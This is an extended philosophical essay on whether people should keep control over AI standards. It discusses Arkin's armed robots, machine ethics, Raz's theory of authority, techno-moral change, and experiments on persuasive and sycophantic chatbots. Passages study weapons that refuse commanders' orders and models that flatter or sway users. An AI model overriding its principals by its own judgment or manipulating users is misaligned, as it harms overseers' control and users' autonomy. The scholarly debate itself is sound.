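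Van de Poel limits his claim to avoid part of this problem. He asks only that people be able to reverse a system's evolution, because he thinks it unrealistic to demand the same for every consequence of its use. But he also holds that an AI system includes the people and institutions around the software. If so, the loss of the radiologists is part of the system's evolution, and restoring a stored copy of the program would reverse the changes to the software but not that loss.

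He could answer that stored copies are just one way to achieve reversibility, and that adaptability lets the hospital correct its current program instead of going back to an old one. The hospital could also follow Collingridge's advice by introducing the program one department at a time and keeping some radiologists reading scans without it, so that an old version could still be put back into use. It would have to pay for these precautions every year, even when nothing went wrong. A rival hospital without them would have lower costs, and Collingridge counted competition among the things that make it hard to change course.

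## The view that machines might judge better than people

A hospital that pays radiologists to keep reading scans without help from its diagnostic program assumes that their judgement is worth preserving. If the program misses fewer tumours than they do, patients could reasonably ask why the hospital wants people to read scans at all. Some engineers and philosophers raise the same question about moral judgement. People are biased and inconsistent, and they judge worse when tired or angry. On this view, a machine that applied human standards more reliably, or had better standards, would do less wrong, so keeping people in authority harms those they misjudge.

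### Soldiers and robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that armed robots could behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and so kill fewer civilians. He uses "autonomy" to mean only that a robot can pick and attack a target without further human help once someone has given it the task, not that it has free will or moral agency.

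His most detailed evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when they did not need to. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. If a comrade injured or killed an innocent person, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report him. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat people.

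A robot feels no anger and does not need to protect itself. Arkin argues that it could therefore hold its fire until it had confirmed its target, even if the enemy destroyed it first. It could also combine information from more sensors than a soldier can. He hopes that robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. This tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

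The report shows that soldiers often fall short of the law, but it gives no rate of unlawful killing, since the 10 per cent includes needless damage to property. It also doesn't show that robots would do better. Arkin thought it was too early to tell, and he listed unsolved problems such as distinguishing fighters from civilians and expressing the laws of war in a form that a machine can reason with. Like people, machines can misjudge a scene because of what they learned earlier, as with the image classifier that detected snow instead of wolves. Some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists would also remain, including unclear orders and pressure for a high body count. A commander could put the same pressure on whoever sets up the robots.

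Christof Heyns objected to delegating killing to machines at all, so lower error rates would not answer his objection. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, traces the disagreement over autonomous weapons to whether they should be judged by their results or on principle.

Arkin's robot would enforce the laws of war, which states wrote and can amend. Soldiers would lose control over the robot's operation, but states would keep control over the standard, except for whatever engineers decided when they turned a treaty into code. His argument supports letting machines apply human standards, but it doesn't support letting them set standards themselves.

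### Machine ethics

Researchers in machine ethics try to make a machine's own decisions respond to moral considerations. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued that engineers should start this work before anyone knows how to build a full moral agent, because computers increasingly act in situations their designers did not foresee. In van de Poel's description, such systems would keep their own development within moral limits.

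The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson worked on the small example of a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot has to leave her alone, remind her again later or tell her doctor. The choice involves duties to do her good, to prevent harm and to respect her autonomy. The Andersons gave a learning program cases in which ethicists agreed on the right answer, and it derived a general rule for balancing the duties. An ethicist who dislikes the rule can read it and propose a change, which nobody could do with the criterion behind Amazon's star ratings.

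Supporters of moral machines have said that they are inevitable, prevent harm, win public trust, prevent immoral use, reason about morality better than humans do, and would teach people about their own morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, find these reasons inadequate. Preventing harm, for instance, may take only good engineering. A lift door that reopens when it touches a passenger protects him without any moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that companies should not sell moral machines until somebody offers better reasons for them.

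Other philosophers have replied that companies may sell these machines by default, so anyone who wants a moratorium must justify it. A care robot also faces a harder problem than a lift door. When a patient refuses her medicine, leaving her alone may harm her health and calling the doctor overrides her wishes, and safety engineering does not settle which matters more. But this shows only that somebody has to weigh the duties. The weights in the Andersons' robot came from ethicists' judgements, so its success would not show that it reasoned better than the ethicists did.

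Van de Poel bases his worry about the added complexity of moral machines on the history of technology. When engineers build a system to control its surroundings more closely, they tend to make it more complex and its parts more tightly connected, which leaves it more vulnerable to unforeseen events. This objection is weak against the Andersons' short rule but much stronger against a system that keeps revising its own morality. He also argues that if only moral machines could keep AI within bounds, people would have good reason to stop developing AI for now, because in 2023 nobody was close to building one. That argument is weaker now that language models have become fluent at moral argument, but their fluency does not reduce the complexity that worries him.

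### Authority as a service

If a machine did judge better than people, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority would seem to favour obeying it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities deserve obedience when they help people do what they already have reason to do.

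Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies the theory to governments that use AI. It has three main parts:

- An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the person (the dependence thesis).
- She should accept the directives as binding if she is likely to comply better with those reasons that way than by following her own judgement (the normal justification thesis).
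- A directive replaces her own judgement of those reasons, instead of joining it as one more consideration (the pre-emption thesis).

A captain entering an unfamiliar harbour follows a local pilot's instructions because the ship is then more likely to miss the rocks. She would lose that benefit if she followed her own hunch whenever she disagreed with the pilot.

None of these conditions requires the authority to be human. Battaglia draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that moral obligations arise from demands that people make on one another and can answer for. She argues that machines cannot take part in that exchange. Her argument may show that a machine cannot command anyone, but people can still have good reason to follow it. The captain also turns when her depth sounder shows shallow water, though nobody thinks it has a right to her obedience. Cyr distinguishes a practical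 authority, which gives people reasons to act, from a theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. A machine might be a theoretical authority on what people ought to do.

A hypothetical example shows what people could gain by deferring to a machine. A city's housing officials decide whether each applicant for a flat is in urgent need. In 1,000 applications, the officials make 100 mistakes and a program makes 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 5 applications. They disagree on 140, of which the program gets 95 right and the officials get 45 right.

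| What the officials do | Mistakes in 1,000 applications |
|---|---|
| Follow their own judgement | 100 |
| Always follow the program | 50 |
| Overrule it in 40 disagreements, picked at random | about 64 |
| Overrule it in 40 disagreements and are right in 25 | 40 |

Officials who overrule the program in 40 disagreements picked at random correct about 13 of its mistakes and add about 27 of their own. If they are right in 25 of the 40, they add only 15. Overruling the program reduces mistakes only if officials are right more than half the times they do it, although they are right in less than a third of all the disagreements.

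Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the policy of always letting a reliable system's output replace the user's own reasons. He worries that people would defer uncritically, that trusted systems would become entrenched as authorities, and that their failures would be hard to notice. He proposes that users weigh the output together with everything else they know, which also maintains their skill. The example shows what can go wrong under his policy if users weigh badly. Which policy is better depends on how well officials recognise the cases in which they have information the program lacks, and this needs to be tested by experiment.

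In *The Service Conception*, Kirby discusses whether Raz's theory needs a further condition, that people reliably believe the authority meets the other conditions. The housing officials could reliably believe that the program makes half as many mistakes only if someone had counted the mistakes, which requires a list of right answers.

### By whose standard the errors were counted

Suppose a panel of senior housing officers wrote that list and treated children in a crowded home as the clearest sign of urgent need. A tenants' association then reviews the same 1,000 files, gives more weight to illness, and reaches the opposite answer from the panel in 120 cases. In those 120 cases, the program had agreed with the panel 110 times, while the officials, who already gave illness some weight, had done so 60 times.

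Every answer is yes or no, so in those 120 cases each decision the panel counted as correct is a mistake on the association's list, and each one it counted as a mistake is correct. The program's total becomes 50 − 10 + 110 = 150 mistakes. The officials' total is 100 − 60 + 60 = 100, the same as before. The decisions haven't changed, but the program now has 50% more mistakes than the officials.

The original 5 per cent measured how closely the program followed the panel. Raz's normal justification thesis requires more than agreement with the panel, because it concerns the reasons that actually apply, and a panel can be wrong about those. A biopsy can show that the program was right about a tumour and every radiologist was wrong. Urgent need has no such test, just as Robbins found no independent test for "suspicious".

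If an official gives different answers to two identical files, at least one answer is wrong by any standard that treats like cases alike, so an observer can detect the error without knowing the right answer. A program can avoid this inconsistency, which is an advantage over people, but it can also make the same mistake every time. To claim that a machine has better standards than people, rather than that it applies their standards more consistently, its supporters have to compare a standard with the moral truth, if there is one.

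### Whether moral truth depends on people

Moral realists hold that moral facts exist and do not depend on anyone's beliefs, preferences or reasoning. If they are right, human control over standards seems to matter only as a means to finding the right answer, and there would be a strong case for letting a machine set the standard if it found moral facts more reliably than people do.

Constructivists think that moral claims are true or false because of what follows from people's own practical commitments, and others base morality on agreement. A chess club meets on Tuesdays because its members agreed to, so no program could discover that the correct day was Thursday. If moral standards are like the club's rule, taking away people's authority over them also takes away what made them correct.

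Much of the disagreement over machine authority depends on this contrast, but philosophers on both sides can blur it. A realist can hold that governing oneself is objectively valuable, so that a city that let a faultless machine write its housing rules would lose something good even if the rules improved. She might still accept that loss for a large enough gain.

Constructivists can also allow for moral expertise. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* discusses Christine Korsgaard's argument that anyone who acts is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. On her view, an act that violates this principle is wrong from every point of view, so a machine that reasoned well could in principle work out that it was wrong. David Velleman holds that all agents aim to understand themselves, which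 gives their different moralities a common core, and that questions about this core also have objective answers.

Even if morality varies from person to person, people are often bad at seeing what follows from their own commitments. A father who sincerely wants to treat his children equally may not notice that he favours one of them. A machine that had watched the family for a year might apply his standard better than he does. It would still have to keep asking him, because he can change his mind.

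Removing human authority over a standard therefore makes it incorrect only if people's actual decision is what made it correct, as in the chess club. This is plausible for how a town divides its money between parks and libraries, but much harder to believe about torture.

### Deciding for oneself

Raz's theory includes an independence condition, which excludes matters that are more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. A program might predict better than a young man which of two women he would be happier with, but he would still have reason to choose for himself.

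Housing officials can hardly appeal to this condition, because they are deciding about other people's homes. The city's residents have a better claim to it when they decide what "urgent need" should mean, even if they decide badly. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that good results cannot fully explain why a democratic decision has authority. In a related argument about AI, *Automatic Authorities* (2024) holds that those who exercise power need the authority to do so, because people otherwise lose their collective self-determination. Both positions seem compatible with letting a program process applications under a definition that the residents or their council wrote.

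In private life, too, people hesitate to take moral conclusions from others. Someone who asks a geographer where Tartu is can simply believe her answer that it is in Estonia. But someone who relies only on an expert's word that eating meat is permissible seems not to have thought the question through himself. Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), presented this difference as a problem for moral realists. If moral facts are as independent of people as Tartu's location is, believing a moral expert should seem equally unremarkable.

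*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) explains the hesitation by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. A person who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to think about similar cases. She usually has to develop these abilities through practice, and cannot get them by hearing the answer. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but on Hills's account his action lacks moral worth because he did not choose it for the reasons that make it right.

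Hills accepts that some people do better to defer. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it, and should have believed the women who pointed it out. McGrath (2023) also argues that moral deference is sometimes appropriate.

These doubts hardly affect Arkin's proposal. The puzzle concerns "pure" deference, in which both people know the same facts and are equally free from bias. A teacher who is angry with a disruptive student can ask a colleague to suggest a grade for the student's essay, and nobody finds that suspicious. A frightened soldier who relies on a machine unaffected by fear is in much the same position, since he needs help to apply a law he already accepts. The doubts are more serious when people defer to a machine about which standards to hold.

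*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that deferring to others on moral questions seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to an equal. If so, people would have no reason to be suspicious of a machine they knew to be their moral superior. But to know that, they would need a list of right answers that did not just repeat somebody's opinions.

The city should care whether its officials have moral understanding, though an applicant it wrongly turns away may not. Officials who only pass on the program's answers get less practice at judging need, and the city then has fewer people who can notice that its definition of need has gone wrong.

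### Refusing an unlawful order

Soldiers also commit crimes because someone orders them to. A court can convict a soldier who obeys a manifestly unlawful order, and some soldiers refuse or intervene. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers to protect them. Perfectly obedient robots would not have intervened. This gives some support to one reason for building moral machines that van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine, which is to prevent people from using machines immorally. Arkin's design included an "ethical governor", a component that blocks any attack that would break the rules engineers have programmed.

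Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses her weapon to commit a war crime. She would have less control over a weapon that could block the attack. Whether people in general would have less control depends on whose standard the weapon enforces. Suppose lawmakers forbid attacks on hospitals, and engineers build a missile that will not launch at any hospital on an official list. This restriction enforces the lawmakers' decision over the commander's. A speed limiter on a lorry similarly restricts the driver by a rule that other people made and can change.

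A weapon that judged the lawfulness of every order would have to replace the commander's evaluation of proportionality with its programmers' or with one it had learned from examples. It would sometimes refuse lawful orders, and troops relying on it could die. An enemy who knew what made it refuse could protect an ammunition store by painting hospital markings on it.

A wrongful strike is usually worse than a wrongful refusal, because nobody can undo a strike, but a commander may still have other weapons after a refusal. This is a reason to let a weapon decline an attack a person has ordered while forbidding it to begin one that nobody has ordered. The reason is weaker for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because the crew may have no time to try anything else.

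Somebody must also decide who can override a weapon's refusal. If the commander can do it alone, the refusal is only a warning. It is still useful, because she can no longer claim ignorance and the record of her override is evidence for a court. If a second officer has to agree, an unlawful attack becomes harder to carry out and people are still accountable for it. Neither arrangement helps much against a government that intends to commit crimes. Its engineers could remove the refusal from every weapon in one software update, whereas it would have to persuade or replace its pilots one by one.

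## The view that technology shapes the standards by which it is judged

Arkin wants machines to enforce standards that people have written, and Robbins wants people to make every evaluation themselves. Both assume that people already have standards of their own. A sceptical tradition in the philosophy of technology holds that people get many of their standards from the technology they live with. For example, a city council might judge its housing program by how many applications it processes in an hour because years of working with computers have led councillors to care about speed. If this happens generally, nobody decides what technology ought to serve without being influenced by it.

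### Reverse adaptation

Langdon Winner, who told the story of Long Island's low bridges that Pitt disputes, set out this view in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argues that large technical systems often involve "reverse adaptation", which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". This reverses the order people usually imagine, in which they choose a goal, pick a tool, use it and compare the result with the goal.

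One of his examples is school testing, where a test meant to measure education came to partly define it. A computer can mark only what a pupil can express by filling in squares on a sheet during a four-hour examination, so many American pupils spent much of their last year at school practising for such tests. An official at the testing organisation said teachers had warned that if the College Board did not test writing, schools would stop valuing it.

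Winner thinks something similar happens to ordinary wants. People want to get about, and where everyone drives, they come to want a car and then the motorways that cars need. They also carry standards such as speed and efficiency from work into the rest of life. He mentions speed-reading courses, which measure reading by information per minute, although a slow reader may think more about the book. He also discusses the French theorist Jacques Ellul's claim that when people judge methods by efficiency alone, they no longer really choose between them, because a machine could make the same selection.

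Organisations also adapt their goals. After the moon landings, NASA proposed one new project after another, and Winner thinks its underlying argument was always that the United States should not break up such a capable team. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that use a lot of electricity while warning the public of an energy crisis.

These examples are weaker evidence about technology than the school test, because organisations of all kinds look for reasons to survive. The American charity that paid for much of the research on polio vaccines turned to birth defects once the vaccines worked, although it had no technology such as rockets to keep in use. Winner's claim is also fairly limited. He accepts that someone is still in charge, and he does not hold that reverse adaptation is universal or always bad. He suggests that researchers could test his theory by working out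 how much of the federal budget it explains, but he does not try this himself, so his examples show that reverse adaptation happens but not how often.

### Mediation

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek studies particular devices instead of a whole technological order. In *Technology design as experimental ethics*, Verbeek (2013) builds on the American philosopher Don Ihde's claim that technologies mediate people's relations with the world. He argues that philosophers should blur the boundary between people and artefacts. His best-known case is the ultrasound scan. Expectant parents who see a fetus on a screen, perhaps with signs of a disorder, may have a new responsibility to decide about something that would once have just happened to them.

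Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, argues that technologies mediate the meaning of values as well as the decisions people make with them. Glass office doors, for instance, lead employees to expect openness from one another, value privacy less, and behave as if someone were always watching. She adds that technologies "co-shape" values without defining them.

The word "co-shape" makes the theory easy to accept but hard to test, because almost everything in an office, including the manager and the rent, helps to shape what employees expect. To find out how glass doors affect those expectations, a researcher would have to compare similar offices with and without them, and ask employees about privacy before and after the doors were installed.

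In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), Verbeek draws on Michel Foucault's late work to argue that people can be free even while technology influences them, so he does not conclude that they have lost control. In his view, people are free to the extent that they can recognise how technologies affect them and help decide what those effects will be.

### Techno-moral change

Tsjalling Swierstra and his colleagues study how a whole society's moral routines change. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) describes Swierstra's distinction between "cold" morality, the routines that people take for granted, and "hot" ethics, the debate that starts when something disrupts those routines. A new technology can turn cold morality into hot ethics.

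This causes trouble for anyone who assesses a technology in advance, because the people who eventually live with it may judge it differently. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009), in *Exploring techno-moral change*, propose that assessors write several scenarios in which a technology and public morals change together. Their example is an imagined pill against obesity. If the pill were safe and cheap, people might start to blame anyone who stayed fat, and employers or insurers might treat refusing it as irresponsible. An assessor who used only today's standards might miss these changes.

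Morals also affect technology. *Forging a fit between technology and morality*, a 2010 history of the Dutch debates on organ donation, describes how moral considerations enabled doctors to develop and use transplants. It concludes that societies have to learn to guide this mutual influence reflectively, which would make little sense if people had no control over it.

### The contraceptive pill and sexual norms

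The pill is the usual example of techno-moral change. Before American regulators approved the first pill as a contraceptive in 1960, many people condemned sex before marriage. Some did so on religious grounds, but the rule also had a practical basis, since an unmarried woman who became pregnant could lose her job, education and reputation. The pill let a woman have sex with little risk of pregnancy and without relying on her partner's cooperation. This weakened the practical reason for the rule, but the rule stayed in place.

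People then had to ask what else supported it. Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Catholic ban on artificial contraception in 1968, but many Catholics used the pill anyway. In Gallup's American polls, the share who thought sex before marriage was wrong fell from 68 per cent in 1969 to about half in 1973. A new routine gradually formed, in which many couples no longer felt the need to justify what they did.

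It is harder to show that the pill caused this. In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) calls its effect on sexual morality "alleged". He argues that a technology cannot act, only influence what people do, so a good explanation has to show how it influenced individuals' choices. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz came close to such an explanation in *The Power of the Pill* (2002). They estimated the pill's effects by comparing American states that gave young unmarried women legal access to it at different times. Earlier access was associated with later marriage and with more women entering professions such as law and medicine.

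Their result is about careers and marriage, not moral beliefs, but it is useful here because the pill's effect on young women depended on laws about the age at which they could consent to treatment, and legislators could change those laws. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, likewise reject the idea that technology determines morals. They argue that technology is one factor among many, and that it may trigger a change, make it possible or push it past a tipping point. Their first case is the decline of duelling in Britain. They suggest that pistols helped duelling spread from aristocrats to tradesmen, after which it no longer distinguished gentlemen from other men.

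The pill had some consequences that nobody had argued for. George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz proposed in 1996 that the pill and legal abortion had weakened the custom that a man should marry a woman he had made pregnant. Women who wanted neither contraception nor abortion could no longer count on a promise of marriage, because men could find partners who did not ask for one. These women lost the protection of a standard they had not rejected, and nobody had decided that they should lose it.

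A change in behaviour can also mislead observers about what people believe. Van de Poel distinguishes what people value from what they think others value. A custom can survive even if most people privately dislike it, because each expects the others to enforce it. He cites surveys showing that female genital cutting is widespread in some countries where few people support it. The rule against sex before marriage may have had less private support by the 1960s than it seemed to. If so, part of the change came from people learning that others supported the rule less than they had assumed.

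### Google Glass and privacy

Historians of the pill have to reconstruct a change that finished decades ago, whereas Kudina and Verbeek (2019) tried to observe one as it happened. *Ethics from Within* examines online discussions of Glass, the spectacles with a camera and an internet connection that Google introduced in 2013, to see how people put new meanings of privacy into words. Kudina and Verbeek hoped to soften Collingridge's dilemma by studying Glass when people were already reacting to it but it was not yet widespread.

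Google had presented privacy as the Google Glass wearer's control over her own data. This did little for the people around her, who could not tell whether she was filming them. As van de Poel and Kudina summarise the findings, people became suspicious of wearers in cinemas, on dates and in gym locker rooms. They began to talk about privacy as something that exists between people, including strangers' courtesy in ignoring one another in public and the chance to have one's awkward moments forgotten.

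The study shows what people said about privacy when they discussed Glass, but not that Glass changed their minds. Someone who objected to cameras in locker rooms may have thought the same for years without having a reason to say so. People who comment online about a gadget are also not a representative sample of the public. Still, the discussions are some evidence against the strongest form of scepticism, since so many people did not accept the idea of privacy that came with the device. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015, though privacy was only one of its problems.

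### How new problems lead people to revise values

Van de Poel and Kudina explain such cases using the ideas of the American pragmatist John Dewey. They regard values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. Dewey called a situation indeterminate when it feels wrong before anyone can say what the problem is. In such a situation, people try applying their existing values and may find that they need to reinterpret them.

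Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate their terms for value change with an example in which Jane and her brother Bob have four slices of bread for lunch. Jane is very hungry and wants all four, but she also believes in justice, which suggests two each. She decides that three for her and one for Bob would be just, because she needs the food more. If this interpretation applies only to the one lunch, it is value dynamism. If many people reach similar conclusions elsewhere and society comes to understand justice as distribution by need, that is value adaptation. In a society with no idea of justice, repeated quarrels over food might lead people to invent one, which would be value emergence.

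They classify Glass mainly as a case of value dynamism. Their example of adaptation is the right to be forgotten. Early enthusiasts wanted the internet to preserve everything, until people began to lose jobs over old photographs or find that a search for their name brought up a crime they had long since been punished for. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain results. Their example of emergence is sustainability, because it became a widely shared value only after industry had damaged the environment on a global scale.

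On this account, technology changes people's values only indirectly. It creates a situation that people find troubling, and they change their values by thinking about it. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022), Philip Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel add that a period of moral uncertainty often comes before the change. When ventilators began to keep people breathing after their brains had stopped working, doctors and families did not know whether to treat these patients as dead, and the concept of brain death came out of that uncertainty.

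Van de Poel and Kudina's account leaves people with much more control than Winner's does, but it may be too optimistic about how people's unease with a technology ends. Employees who dislike working behind glass doors may decide on reflection that openness is worth the loss of privacy, or they may just get used to the doors. Their unease disappears either way. Van de Poel and Kudina can answer that whether a solution works depends partly on its actual effects, not only on how people feel about it. If constant visibility harms employees, it continues to harm them after they stop complaining. But somebody has to recognise the harm as a harm, and the employees may have lost the standard they would need to do so.

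### Experiments on machine advice

Experiments can separate a machine's influence from other changes that happen at the same time. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, either by switching a runaway trolley to another track or by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant first read advice from ChatGPT, which had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. Participants tended to follow the advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. In the bridge case, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

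In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers then tested whether the arguments made the difference. People followed advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons. This was also true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human adviser, so the readiness to follow unexplained advice is not specific to machines. The researchers suggest that people take advice as an easy way out of a dilemma.

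People can also absorb a view from a tool that helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants argued for that side more often than people who wrote alone, and a survey straight afterwards showed that their own opinions had moved towards it. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it, before or afterwards, did not reduce the effect.

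In the 2025 study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message, and 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues with 1,604 participants, found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a model that took their side became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends.

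None of these experiments measured a lasting change in standards. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest, but they measured opinions on particular issues. A participant who accepts pushing the stranger off the bridge has changed one answer. To find out whether her standard had changed, researchers would have to question her again weeks later, without giving her the advice, about other cases, such as a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. They would also need to know whether she applied the new view when it was inconvenient for her. The historical cases describe lasting changes in standards but can't isolate the part that technology played.

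### From "shaped by" to "not controlled by"

Even if technology shapes people's standards as much as Winner feared, it doesn't follow that nobody controls them. The sceptic must also assume that people control a standard only if nothing else has shaped it. On that assumption, a woman who values honesty because her parents did doesn't control that standard, and neither does a citizen who thinks slavery is obviously wrong partly because he grew up under laws against it. Nobody would ever have controlled any standard, so technology could not have taken that control away.

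People who did not set a standard may still be able to understand and revise it, as judges do with law they inherited. For example, people noticed that the school test Winner described was changing what schools valued, and in 2005 the College Board added an essay to its main test. It later made the essay optional and then largely dropped it. People made these decisions by arguing about what the test was for. The changes were slow to come, since Winner had described the problem in 1977.

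Technology has also changed the idea of human control. *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues, 2022) describes an older engineering view that a person controls a system if she can physically intervene. Autonomous systems made that view look inadequate, so philosophers, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, proposed better definitions. Although machines prompted this revision, anyone can still read the arguments for it and reject them.

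The comparison with parents and laws offers only limited reassurance. Children meet other families as they grow up and can ask their parents to explain themselves. A parliament publishes its laws, and opponents can campaign to repeal them. But a recommender system may show each user something different, so users cannot easily compare their experiences or find out what they have not seen. Winner accepted the objection that society has always shaped people's needs, but replied that modern organisations stimulate needs much more deliberately than any earlier society did. In his view, a craving for the latest product is real but not autonomous, because a company needed its customers to have it.

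### Influence that people can examine

Whether people can examine an influence therefore depends on how it works. They can do so if they are able to discover it and if it relies on considerations they can assess, so that it would fail if those considerations were bad. The public argument over the pill mostly met these conditions. The writing assistants failed the first, because most users did not notice the bias. Krügel and colleagues' participants knew they had received advice, but it swayed them just as much when it came without reasons, so their agreement did not depend on the quality of the argument. The ineffective warnings suggest that telling people about an influence is not enough to let them resist it.

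A machine can also influence people in a way they can examine. In an experiment published in 2024 by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a language model talked with people who believed conspiracy theories and offered evidence against each person's version. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. The participants could have checked the evidence, although few probably did. These were beliefs about facts, and there would be no comparable evidence to offer in a similar experiment on moral standards.

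Childhood is a difficulty for this test, because small children cannot assess most of what their parents teach them. The philosopher John Christman offers a way round this by asking whether a person who reflected on how she came to hold a value would feel alienated from it. A man who learned as a child to keep his promises may be glad that he did, but a user who discovers that an app has made her envious to keep her scrolling will probably not be glad of her envy.

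But the man looks back with standards that his upbringing also gave him, and the user might have been glad too if the app had worked on her for longer. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Such people may sincerely approve of their new preferences. The flattery experiment shows how this could happen with machines. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, so many would have endorsed its influence if asked, partly because of that same influence.

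Endorsement alone therefore cannot settle the matter. But requiring an endorsing standard that nothing has shaped would be a mistake, because it brings back the premise that would leave nobody in control of anything. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can replace any plank as long as they stand on others. Similarly, to judge a standard that technology has shaped, people need another standard that the same technology did not shape.

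People can often find a standard that the technology did not shape. When Europeans argued about search engines, they could look to older rules such as Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act of 1974, which allows some convictions to be disregarded after a time. Other people can also help. Those who objected to Google Glass were mostly the people around the wearers, and an employee who has just come from an office with solid doors may notice what her new colleagues have stopped noticing. This kind of check weakens as more people use the same few systems, because fewer of them have been shaped by anything else.

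A standard is not better just because it is older or comes from an independent outsider. People who condemned sex before marriage in 1960 had formed their views when pregnancy was hard to avoid, so the technology of their time, or the lack of it, had shaped those views too. Comparing the older and newer moralities can show people which of their standards they have never had to defend, but they still have to decide which morality is right.

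## Objections to making control a design requirement

Once people have decided which standards a machine should follow, engineers need requirements that they can build to and test. "The car must stop within 40 metres from 60 kilometres an hour" is one, because a tester can measure the distance. Critics doubt that engineers can build to a requirement such as "The car must remain under meaningful human control", and some doubt that they should.

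### What the phrase asks for

The most common objection is that the concept of control is vague. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military law and operations, wrote in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) still found no universally accepted definition.

In 2023 Robbins, who wants to keep machines out of evaluation, distinguished several meanings of each word in "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" may describe the human, who then needs the right abilities or qualifications, or the control, which then has to make a real difference. It may also refer to whatever is meaningful in life, so that people go on deciding what is good or beautiful. The "human" may be the designer, the operator, the person whom the system judges, or a government. It may also mean only that the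 machine decides in a human-like way, which is how Robbins reads the tracking condition. The "control" may be over the training data, the inputs, the outputs, the places where a system may operate, or people's own idea of a good life.

Many of these readings are compatible. A company can both check its training data and train its operators. But some lead to requirements that no engineer could meet together. Robbins describes looking drivers in the eye when he cycles through a city, to make sure they have seen him. Suppose an automated car replaces eye contact with a sign on its bonnet that lights up when the car will let a cyclist pass. If the "human" is the operator, the person at the wheel must be able to override the car and drive on at any time. If the "human" is the cyclist, she must be able to rely on the sign, so the override must not work until she has crossed.

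The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argued in 2023 that people should decide what control is for before deciding who should have it. She lists five purposes, which the table applies to a program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend if released on parole.

| Purpose | What it might require |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Board members overrule the program only in the kinds of case where tests show that this reduces mistakes |
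| Responsibility and accountability | A particular member has good reason to rely on the program and answers for the result |
| Morality and dignity | A person makes the final decision in every case |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Prisoners can understand how the program scored them and challenge the score |
| Institutional stability | The public can see people in charge, whether or not they change any decisions |

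The purpose also determines what the program has to explain. If the purpose is safety, a board member may only need to know when not to trust the program. Davidovic separates accountability from responsibility because accountability sometimes requires only the reasons for a decision, which software may be able to supply, while responsibility, at least for now, requires a person.

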